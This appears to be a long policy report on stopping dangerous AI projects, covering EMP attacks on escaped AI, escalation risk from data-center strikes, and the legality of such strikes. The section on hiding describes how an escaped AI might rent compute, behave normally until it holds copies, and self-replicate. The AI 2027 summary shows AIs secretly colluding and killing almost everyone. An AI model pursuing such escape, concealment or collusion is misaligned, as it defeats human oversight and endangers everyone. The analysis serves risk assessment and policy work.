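One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area would get less than half of the maximum field strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than three quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because each one disturbs the atmosphere that helps produce the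 pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be.

Vermeer thinks the plan could work only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse disables enough of the electronics, which nobody can know without setting off a weapon.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
3. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers do not mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

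He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to cover the whole world. The third is a problem even if the weapons work perfectly, because people would lose much of their electricity, communications and computing, while the AI might survive in shielded robots or restart from backups. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the RAND study, expects shutdowns of critical infrastructure on this scale to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. When the targets are known, Vermeer prefers cutting power to a group of data centers or a region.

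A government would also have to be sure that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which people playing senior American officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The players needed to know who was behind the attack before they could respond. Real officials may face similar confusion over much smaller events. In November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a technology contact thought superintelligence might have caused a series of outages in the United States, although Mullin was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies blamed a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

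Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread but would cripple essential services and probably leave some connections working. His other two options are "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would compete with the AI for computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the escaped one. The hunter/killer might need so much freedom that people would lose control of it too. Vermeer rates these two AI tools as more likely to work than the other options, though neither exists yet.

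### Whether an escaped AI could hide

The optimistic view is that an AI would never spread to millions of unknown machines. If it needed thousands of advanced chips, most of which belong to five companies, it could run only in data centers, where owners track usage and pay large electricity bills. On this view, somebody would notice it, and a few companies could shut it down.

This is a good argument about an AI that needs a lot of computing power to do research or run a large operation, but an AI needs much less to survive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 25 of them can hold a model with a trillion weights, or 13 if each weight is compressed to a single byte. The compressed model would fit on a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. A thousand uncompressed copies would need about 25,000 chips, or 0.05% of a world supply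 equivalent to 50 million H100s. An AI with money or a human helper could rent them like any other customer.

Household devices are a much worse place for an escaped AI to run. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an article in an investment newsletter, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a model with 26 billion weights among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. Running a model with a trillion weights in the same way would take nearly 600 boxes and would probably be slower.

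The researchers also tested whether an AI could spread by itself. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, installed a smaller model on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the fifth. However, the researchers had made the devices easy to access, and GLM-5.2 was larger than the model it installed. The test therefore does not show that a small model can copy itself across ordinary homes, though Anthropic estimates that small models could have the necessary skills by the end of 2026. One expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's warning.

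Pessimists reply that the AI would also know it depended on one site. If it could plan well enough to be dangerous, it could behave normally until it had copies, money or helpers elsewhere. By the time people saw a reason to destroy the data center, destroying it would no longer be useful. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an AI has broken free but still relies on computers that authorities can identify. A patient AI would try to shorten that period or get through it unnoticed.

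Waiting carries risks for the AI too. Developers replace their models every few months, and Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI expecting to be replaced might take large risks before it was ready. It would also have to hide its preparations from monitoring that may improve while it waits. The agents in the OpenAI incident were not patient or careful, which is mildly reassuring about the systems of 2026. But their behavior is weak evidence about a more capable AI, which would appear to behave well if it were waiting successfully.

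Governments could shorten the search by controlling the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that stop working unless they receive regular authorization. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need stronger protection against tampering. An AI that depended on such chips would stop when their authorization ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. However, every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part, because an escaped AI could keep running on any chips without this control.

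## Would a strike lead to a wider war?

A strike might target a government that refused to control its chips or close a forbidden data center, and that government's response could do far more harm than the bombs. TechRadar, covering Stokes's proposals, called bombing Chinese data centers effectively a declaration of war, and China's leaders would probably agree. But countries at war may stop fighting after a few days, or may end up using nuclear weapons.

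### How the fighting could spread

The simplest response to a strike is to bomb the attacker's data centers. Leaders can present this as fair, and it gives both sides an obvious place to stop. The attacker would also have trouble objecting on principle. If a country's lead in AGI justifies bombing it, the United States is a more obvious target than China, since it has been ahead so far.

A country that can't reach the attacker's data centers may hit something else. China could attack American bases in Japan or Guam much more easily than a data center campus in Indiana, but an attack on Japan would involve a country the United States has promised to defend. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, so countries that merely hosted American forces suffered some of the damage. Each new target adds victims who had no part in the original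 dispute and may want revenge.

A victim may also mistake a limited strike for the start of a general attack. Radar can't show whether an approaching missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and leaders may have less than half an hour to decide what to do. China has a field of nuclear missile silos in Inner Mongolia, the same region as Huawei's Horinger data center, so officers who saw missiles heading there might not know which was the target. If the data center also handled military communications, losing it could leave commanders short of information when they most needed it.

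War can also start because each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm from a surprise attack on its AI project. Striking first would prevent the attack but bring 20 units of harm through retaliation and lost allies. The country does better to wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 20%. If a false report raises its estimate from 15% to 25%, it has reason to strike at once. A rival that learns of the report then has reason to strike before the country does.

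Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI development. They consider it especially plausible when the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others. That promise would be hard to believe while the countries were preparing to attack each other.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites, so the attackers could be fairly sure of surviving any retaliation. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each destroy the other's cities. A successful strike on a data center would leave that ability intact, so the attacker would have to rely on the victim not to use it.

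A country whose data center was destroyed in a single conventional strike seems unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons, though a series of smaller responses could still lead to their use. Nuclear retaliation would invite the country's own destruction, which is why Yudkowsky doubts that even North Korea would attempt it. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

But a strike on an AI project could be more dangerous than other limited attacks. One of the main arguments for bombing a rival's project is that superintelligence might let its owner disarm everyone else. If the victim's leaders believe this too, and the attacker's own project is still running, they may expect their nuclear weapons to become useless before long. They would then have reason to threaten nuclear war while the threat still worked. This fear would be weaker under a real worldwide halt, because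 the attackers would have stopped their own projects too.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI could also make nuclear deterrence less stable long before anyone built superintelligence. Fast autonomous weapons could attack command systems, and a country that believed, even wrongly, that a rival could find its hidden submarines and missiles could put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. AI may speed up military decisions, leaving leaders less time to call each other. A strike on a data center would be especially dangerous if both sides were already worried that their nuclear weapons were vulnerable to attack.

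An early Chinese reaction to the idea was hostile. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, a September 2026 editorial in the state-run newspaper, responded to Stokes's CNAS report. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism, noted that both countries are nuclear powers, and said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. The editorial is not government policy and did not specify how China would respond. But it treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back and did not discuss whether AGI might be dangerous. Chinese leaders might take an official American warning about superintelligence the same way.

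The danger would also add up if enforcement required repeated strikes, even if each one looked fairly safe. If each strike on a nuclear power had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, ten strikes over several decades would together have about an 18% chance.

### If only missiles are left

MAIM's supporters hope to rely mostly on cyberattacks, which are much less likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that cyberattacks will keep working. A large state-backed project would probably have far better security than AI companies had in 2025. It could also use many AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance could keep out saboteurs. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, a rival could threaten the project only with missiles, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

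In one scenario, a country has started to hide its most advanced AI work, and a rival wrongly concludes that the work is going on in a particular data center. To keep its threats believable, the rival considers firing missiles at the site, which could start a nuclear war.

A government could turn to missiles even if its rival's cybersecurity were imperfect. A cyberattack that delays a project by a week is of little use to a government that thinks it has a month left to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. Deterrence could also become unstable if just one important rival lacked good enough hackers and had to rely on missiles.

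Nobody knows whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Data centers as heavily secured as those of OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027", don't exist so far, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that AI can be good at attacking too. If attackers keep the advantage, governments will still have alternatives to missiles, such as cyberattacks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM requires every important government to know how seriously the others take the danger. They recall a saying from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. President Kennedy reportedly said something similar in October 1962, after an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on the most dangerous day of the crisis.

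Hendrycks and colleagues count on announced escalation ladders and remote sites to keep a strike from looking like a general attack and to reduce pressure for revenge. Both measures would probably help, but neither would give a government a new way to stop a project once cyberattacks had failed. An announced ladder can also pressure a government to attack, because if it promises a strike and then hesitates, others will be less likely to believe its next threat. Remote sites have a drawback too, because countries often put their nuclear missiles in remote areas.

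Supporters of MAIM can reply that an unrestrained race might be even more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing would increase the risk of nuclear war, but they can't say whether deterrence would increase it more. They think deterrence deserves particular attention if a catastrophe or domination by a rival seems imminent. But they expect it to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will eventually make large data centers unnecessary. They think escalation is quite plausible if rivals are still threatening each other by then. They prefer international agreements with inspections and strong penalties, such as severe economic sanctions.

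### Threats of attack in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates how such a crisis might develop. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage. China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a heavily guarded site that is cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

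By August, American officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave the other side defenseless. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers with bombs or missiles, as a last resort. Some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. A war over AI could therefore quickly spread to Taiwan.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest AI is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. Stopping to investigate would let DeepCent, the Chinese project, catch up unless the US government sabotaged it or negotiated a treaty. By this point, sabotage would probably require missile strikes. The officials and executives overseeing OpenBrain consider both sabotage and a treaty extreme and unlikely.

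In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, neither country attacks the other's data centers. The two countries' AIs later negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves the AIs' own goals, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer. Better security leaves the two countries' hackers deadlocked, and China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. By February 2028 it is making vague threats of war, possibly nuclear. The president decides to press on, hoping that China won't fight or that he can make a deal before a war goes nuclear. That summer, the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty that averts the war.

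The story draws on tabletop exercises, but its events are invented. The fact that nobody bombs a data center in it, like the rest of the plot, is not evidence about how real governments would behave. The story is more useful as an illustration of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, because security improves, cyberattacks become less effective and governments start thinking about war. It also shows how deterrence could fail even if leaders understood the threat, since the president knows that China might attack but thinks the prize is worth the risk.

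Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, considers the same problem in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. If everyone could see that the United States would reach superintelligence three months before China, he writes, China might have to choose between giving up and doing something drastic, perhaps bombing American data centers. He thinks that in the best case this would give the two countries a chance to make a deal. Fear of falling behind can make a government more willing to compromise, but also more willing to attack.

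### What recent attacks can show

The attacks of 2026 show that governments will retaliate in kind for strikes on data centers. Ukraine hit Yandex about two weeks after Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years and were already bombing each other's power plants and factories, so attacking data centers too was a much smaller step than starting a war over a data center would be.

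Russia also has nuclear weapons and did not use them in response to the Yandex strikes, but this is only slightly reassuring. Russia had not used them in June 2025 either, when Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so few people would have expected a nuclear response to the loss of some servers. Iran's attacks in the Gulf are no better as a test, because they also took place during a war and the countries Iran hit had no nuclear weapons.

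India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, are a closer comparison. In February 2019, India bombed what it said was a militant training camp in Pakistan. Pakistan responded with air strikes the next day and captured an Indian pilot, whom it soon released. In May 2025, the two countries fought for four days with missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire. Both times India said it was targeting militants and avoiding Pakistan's armed forces, at least at first, which gives some support to the idea that announcing limited aims can help contain a conflict.

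They also show that a conventional attack on a nuclear power does not have to lead to nuclear war. However, neither government thought that losing a militant camp would decide which of them survived. The United States or China might think that losing a superintelligence project would, and no country has yet bombed another to stop such a project.

### Weighing extinction against nuclear war

The dispute between people who would order a strike and people who would not can be written as an inequality. Suppose that a strike lowers the chance of human extinction by *a* and raises the chance of nuclear war by *b*. Let *r* be the harm of nuclear war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. If nothing else mattered, the strike would be worthwhile only if

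*a* > *b* × *r*

Here *a* is the amount by which the strike reduces the chance that AI will cause extinction, not that chance itself. A strike that merely delays the project may reduce the chance very little. Yudkowsky's view that preventing extinction matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange means that *r* is less than 1, which does not by itself justify a strike.

Suppose two advisers disagree only about the danger of AI. One thinks the project has a 1% chance of causing extinction if nobody attacks it, and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. Both expect a strike to cut that chance by a fifth and to raise the chance of nuclear war by 5 percentage points. Both set *r* at 0.25, which is roughly right for a war that kills two billion of the world's eight billion people, if only those deaths count. These numbers are invented.

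| Chance of extinction without a strike | Reduction from the strike (*a*) | Added war risk times harm (*b* × *r*) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.25% | Do not strike |
| 90% | 18% | 1.25% | Strike |

Better information about the risk of war might not resolve the advisers' disagreement. The one who fears AI would favor a strike even if it raised the chance of nuclear war by 70 percentage points, while the other would oppose it unless the increase was below 0.8 points. To agree about a strike, they would have to agree on how dangerous the AI was.

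For someone in between, the other numbers matter more. An adviser who put the chance of extinction at 10% would narrowly favor this strike, since *a* would be 2%. If the strike removed only a tenth of the danger, *a* would fall to 1% and the adviser would oppose it. The strike could easily have that small an effect if the target had spare chips and copies of its work elsewhere.

The value of *r* is partly a moral judgment. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, while survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might set *r* at 0.01. With that value, even the adviser who put the AI risk at 1% should favor the strike, because *a* would be 0.2% and *b* × *r* only 0.05%. Many people would distrust a calculation in which a small change in a guess about the distant future can justify risking billions of lives now.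 If a nuclear war might prevent civilization from recovering, *r* would be much higher.

*b* is also hard to estimate because it depends on what would happen without the strike. If an unrestrained AI race would probably lead to nuclear war anyway, a strike that stopped the race might add little to that risk, or even reduce it. But if the strike convinced other countries that they had to race, it would make both dangers worse. The project's owner might also move it somewhere secret and spend less time on safety, in which case *a* could be negative.

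The calculation above assumes that the attacker has found the right target. If there is only a 60% chance that the dangerous project is at the site, the more worried adviser's *a* falls from 18% to 10.8%, while the risk of war stays about the same. The danger of error also grows with the number of governments willing to attack, because a mistake by any one of them could start a war. If five governments study a harmless site independently, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will make the mistake.

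The inequality also leaves out the precedent a strike would set. The *Global Times* warns that governments could label supercomputers, chip factories, power grids and communications hubs as strategic threats. China has an obvious interest in making that argument, but it applies to every country. Once one government has bombed a data center because of what it might produce, others can use the same excuse with weaker evidence, and the first government's estimate of *b* would not include the resulting wars.

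The inequality also leaves out the workers whom the strike would kill and the people who would lose services they depend on. It compares a strike only with doing nothing. A power cut or a successful cyberattack with half the benefit might be a better choice if it carried a tenth of the risk of war.

Deciding whether to threaten strikes requires a different calculation from deciding whether to carry one out. If a threat persuades 95 out of 100 governments not to start a dangerous project, the world benefits from all 95 decisions and risks war over only five projects. This is the best argument for making the threat, for both MAIM's supporters and Yudkowsky. But when one of those five governments goes ahead, the leaders who made the threat must decide whether to bomb a particular site. The strike might fail the inequality even if the threat was a good idea, and the leaders would still be under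 pressure to keep their word.

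## Would a strike be lawful?

A leader about to order a promised strike would face two legal questions: whether the country may use force against the other country at all, and whether the particular building is a lawful target. Separate bodies of law govern these questions, so a strike could meet the requirements of one and still violate the other. In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security, March 2026), the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain that the rules on targets bind the aggressor and the victim equally.

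Whether a strike is lawful affects how the attacked country may respond, even though no police force would arrest the attacker. A country that suffers an unlawful armed attack may defend itself by force and ask its allies for help. It has no such right against a lawful strike, so governments' views of the law could influence how far a war spreads.

### Threats and force in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. A few lawyers have argued that this wording doesn't cover a brief strike that takes no territory and topples no government. MIRI's draft treaty rules out both aims, so a strike under it would fit this argument. Most lawyers reject the argument because the same sentence also forbids force used in any other way that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes.

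In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that if using force in some situation would be illegal, threatening to use it there is illegal too. Yudkowsky's plan and MAIM both rely on warnings that governments would give long before any strike, so under this opinion the warnings would themselves be illegal if the strikes would be. The judges also observed that deterrence works only if the intention to use force is credible. A government that wants its rivals to believe a threat can't easily tell a court that it didn't intend to carry it out.

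Even a brief threat can be unlawful. In 2000, the Surinamese navy ordered an oil rig to leave disputed waters within 12 hours or face the consequences. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 2007 that this was an unlawful threat of force against Guyana, which had licensed the drilling. An announced escalation ladder that ends in missile strikes would be far more explicit. Vague remarks about keeping all options open are harder to classify, and governments often make them without legal penalty. The vagueness that Hendrycks and Khoja partly defend is therefore legally safer than the exact warnings that Yudkowsky wants.

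### Self-defense before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Neither training a model nor building a weapon is an armed attack. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found no rules limiting a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Spending ten years building a better army does not give a country's neighbors the right to bomb it, and a country that builds superintelligence for its armed forces starts from the same legal position.

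Many governments accept that a state may defend itself before an attack has begun. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed into New York State and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

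A half-built data center clearly fails Webster's test, and a training run that will last months almost certainly does too. Trying milder measures first helps a government show that force was a last resort, but it is also evidence that the government had a choice of means and plenty of time to deliberate.

The British and American governments use a looser standard. They hold that a threat can be imminent before anyone knows when or where the attack will happen, and they consider how much harm it would do and whether the defender will get another chance to prevent it. If a country expected a rival's AI to disable its nuclear weapons, MAIM's supporters could argue that its last chance to prevent this would pass when the recursion finished. But the country would still need evidence that the rival meant to attack, and a rival that wanted superintelligence to cure diseases might build much the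 same system.

Yudkowsky's argument is harder to fit within self-defense because, in the danger he describes, the operators are not attacking anyone and would die along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues base the draft treaty's military measures on self-defense, but their reading requires governments to accept a broader right of self-defense than even Britain and the United States do.

The legal case for a strike would be stronger if an escaped AI were already shutting down hospitals in other countries, since the harm would have begun. The United States has claimed a right to strike armed groups inside a country that is unable or unwilling to stop them, for example Islamic State in Syria. A government that refused to disconnect such an AI would arguably be unwilling too. However, many states reject this doctrine even for armed groups, and nobody has applied it to software.

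### The Security Council's verdict on Osirak

Israel claimed self-defense after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Every member of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council told Israel to refrain from further attacks "or threats thereof". It recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and it found that Iraq was entitled to redress, though it imposed no sanctions. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent for enforcing a ban, but legally it is a precedent against such strikes.

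The resolution does less to weaken the legal case for striking a country that refuses all inspection. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors, and the Council was partly worried that Israel had undermined the inspection system. A state that kept inspectors out of a huge data center could not complain that a strike undermined inspections. The Council passed no resolution condemning Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007, but that is weak evidence that the law has changed, because Syria denied having a reactor and could hardly demand redress for losing one.

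### What the Council could authorize

The Security Council can authorize force even when nobody has attacked anyone. It first has to determine that there is a threat to international peace, and its members decide what counts as one. In 1992 they declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and nothing in the UN Charter would stop them from treating dangerous training runs the same way. Authorization needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

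A coalition enforcing a worldwide halt could get Security Council authorization, but MAIM's main rivals could not. If the United States and China had agreed on a halt, neither would veto a resolution against a small country that broke it, and the other three permanent members might go along. Under MAIM, the likely targets are the United States, China and perhaps Russia, each of which could veto any resolution authorizing a strike on itself.

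The Council could also impose a ban on countries that had never signed one. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whatever treaties it had joined. A similar resolution on AI would make a training run in an outside country a breach of international law, but it would not automatically permit an attack. In 2003, the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of later resolutions had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force, but most governments and international lawyers disagreed. North Korea's first nuclear test alarmed the Council, but it voted unanimously for sanctions and relied expressly on the part of the Charter that covers measures short of force.

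### Consent, and the state that never signed

A government may invite foreign forces to act on its territory, as Iraq did against Islamic State in 2014. A treaty could give this consent in advance, with each member agreeing to a strike on its own data centers if it cheated. But a strike would come when the government then in power objected to it, and lawyers disagree about whether the earlier consent would still make the strike lawful. The UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and a treaty that permitted aggression would be void.

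A few treaties offer partial precedents. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the union has never sent troops under that clause against a government's will. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. The clause did not mention force, and the two sides still dispute whether it allowed any. MIRI's draft is much clearer about what members would be agreeing to. But its rule that members may attack a country that has left the agreement is doubtful, because a state's consent hardly counts if the state can't withdraw it.

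The hardest case is a country that never joined the treaty. Treaties bind only the states that accept them, so this country would not breach the treaty by training a forbidden model. Even a breach would not by itself permit a strike, since the ordinary remedies for a broken obligation exclude force. The coalition could still use the sanctions and visa bans in MIRI's draft, which states may impose without proving a legal violation, subject to any trade agreements they have signed. But if these measures failed and the Council did not act, the coalition would have to argue self-defense or necessity to justify a strike.

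#### Necessity

Necessity excuses a state for breaking an international obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The rules of the UN's International Law Commission also require that the act not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. One of the Commission's examples is the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more of it reached the beaches. No government protested, including Liberia, where the ship was registered. But the crew had left, the wreck was on nobody's territory, and the oil was already coming ashore.

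The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube. The judges accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain to happen, but found Hungary's fears too speculative. A 10% chance of extinction would not meet this standard. Yudkowsky believes the danger is close to certain, but a government that agreed with him would have to prove it to people who do not.

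A state also can't plead necessity if it helped create the danger, which would be a problem for the United States and China, whose companies have done the most to develop AI. The Commission says that necessity can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. Some lawyers think a small strike might violate Article 2(4) without amounting to aggression, in which case a state might still be able to plead necessity, but no court has approved bombing another country on this ground.

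### Covert and cyber sabotage

Secrecy does not make force lawful. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer. France at first denied responsibility but later apologized and paid New Zealand $7 million. A government that secretly hired criminals to burn down a data center would be just as responsible as one that sent its own agents. Claiming self-defense would also be awkward, because Article 51 requires a state to report its actions to the Security Council immediately.

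Lawyers usually judge a cyberattack by its scale and effects. They treat it as a use of force if it does the sort of damage a bomb would. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, regards Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but its experts disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

Code that only spoiled a training run would leave the building and chips undamaged, so most lawyers would probably not call it force, though France has suggested that a cyberattack can be force even without physical damage. Spoiling the run could still be unlawful interference in a decision that belongs to the target state. Many governments would also call it a violation of sovereignty, but Britain doesn't recognize a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace. A worm that overheated the chips until they failed, or wrecked a power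 station, would be legally much closer to a bombing.

A treaty member that cheats has less legal protection against milder cyberattacks than a country that never signed. If one state breaks an obligation, the states it has wronged may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but stop short of force. The coalition would have to demand compliance first, and its response would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A cyberattack that interrupts a forbidden training run might well qualify. The same operation against a country that had never signed would not be a countermeasure, because that country would not have breached the treaty.

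### When a data center becomes a military objective

A strike on a country at peace would start an armed conflict, so the rules on targets would apply from the first missile. The main test is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Everything else is civilian, and nobody may attack it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

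Schmitt explains the test in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer in Just Security. An attacker must assess each object separately and can't declare an enemy's whole energy sector, or by extension its whole AI industry, a target. Calling a building "critical" or "essential" makes no legal difference. An ordinary building isn't military by nature, so it normally becomes a target only through its present use or its intended future use, which the Protocol calls its purpose.

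A data center that stores military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would easily meet the first half of the test, an effective contribution. Klonowska and Schmitt contrast it with one that holds only the personnel files of government park rangers. They consider this threshold fairly low, so the second half, the definite advantage, often matters more. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between its owner and the army is not enough.

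Whether training a model makes a data center a lawful target may depend on when the training happens. The Intercept (2026) reported that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude to speed up its air strikes on Iran, and that Anthropic had built Claude partly at Amazon's site in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told the outlet that a data center could become a target if it is currently training a model that helps conduct military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt agree about current training but say that past training is not enough. A site that finished a military model last month and now trains a shopping assistant is therefore civilian again, unless the military is due to use it again. An attacker would need very recent intelligence, and by the time the attacker was certain that the model was dangerous, training might have ended and the building might no longer be a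 lawful target.

An object does not become a military objective merely because armed forces might use it someday. Schmitt discusses warehouses of the Russian retailer Wildberries, which Ukraine attacked in July 2026, saying they supplied parts for drones. The warehouses were civilian if they held ordinary electronics that the armed forces might eventually buy, but were military objectives if they regularly passed parts to the armed forces. A general-purpose AI model is much like the ordinary electronics, since any army could find a use for it. An attacker would need reliable evidence that the particular army it was fighting was going to use that particular model.

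The test in Article 52(2) fits one of the two main arguments for striking AI projects much better than the other. Supporters of MAIM fear that a rival will turn superintelligence into weapons, and good evidence of such a plan could make the data center a military objective. Yudkowsky fears an AI that would kill everyone, including its owners. Such a disaster would not contribute to the owner's military action, and preventing it would not give the attacker a military advantage in the ordinary sense.

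A strike meant as a warning has a similar weakness. Schmitt says that political, economic or psychological advantages do not count as military advantages, and neither does general pressure on the enemy to give up. A government that hit a minor data center to show it was serious about AI would be choosing its target to send a political message. Unlike most states, the United States also treats objects that sustain a war economically, such as oil for export, as military targets, but only if they are connected to an enemy's ability to fight.

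An attacker who doubts whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. Klonowska and Schmitt describe doubt as a matter of degree that depends on both the value of the target and the harm from a mistake. Someone who feared extinction could argue that the target is valuable enough to justify acting on weaker evidence. That argument would be fair if the attacker were unsure where a known military program was located, but it would not help if the attacker were certain that the project was civilian.

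### When civilians use the same building

Most large data centers have many customers, so an attacker's target would often be dual-use. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that on the dominant view, the entire physical object can become a military objective if part of it makes an effective contribution to military action. On a campus with a dozen buildings, however, the attacker has to judge each building separately. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where the army uses only some of the storage tanks. The other tanks remain civilian, even if the depot is considered a single facility.

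*Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, a law center at the US military academy at West Point, divides a data center into the building and its support systems, the servers, and the data. Under this approach, lawyers would ask whether each part qualifies as a military target. That would make a precise cyberattack easier to justify legally than a bomb, since a bomb that hits the military servers will probably burn the civilian ones too.

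An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments disagree about which harm to count. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a single building that has become a military objective, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. All three count harm to civilians inside the building and damage to neighboring buildings.

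Lost services are harder to count. Klonowska and Schmitt would include foreseeable deaths from the loss of medical systems, but not the annoyance of losing access to bank accounts, unless the lost access led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers disagree on whether a computer that stops working without physically breaking has been damaged, and on whether civilian data is an object. Depending on the answers, the permanent loss of a hundred thousand terabytes of data could weigh heavily or hardly at all.

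Backups also affect the comparison between military advantage and civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that an attacker must assess whether a strike offers a definite advantage without considering the owner's backups. Klonowska and Schmitt likewise think that a site can be a military objective even if its data is also stored elsewhere, but that the advantage is then smaller, so the law permits less civilian harm. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer keeps its model weights in three cities and can borrow chips from other companies, a strike would gain only some time, and the civilian harm would have to be correspondingly small.

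The attacker must also take all feasible precautions. If a cyberattack would cut off the military users without starting a fire, or a missile could hit one wing instead of the whole building, the attacker would have to choose the less harmful method, at least in the Red Cross's view. Attackers often lack such methods, and they are not required to do what isn't feasible. But a great power that claimed to have excellent hackers would have to explain why it used a bomb instead of a cyberattack.

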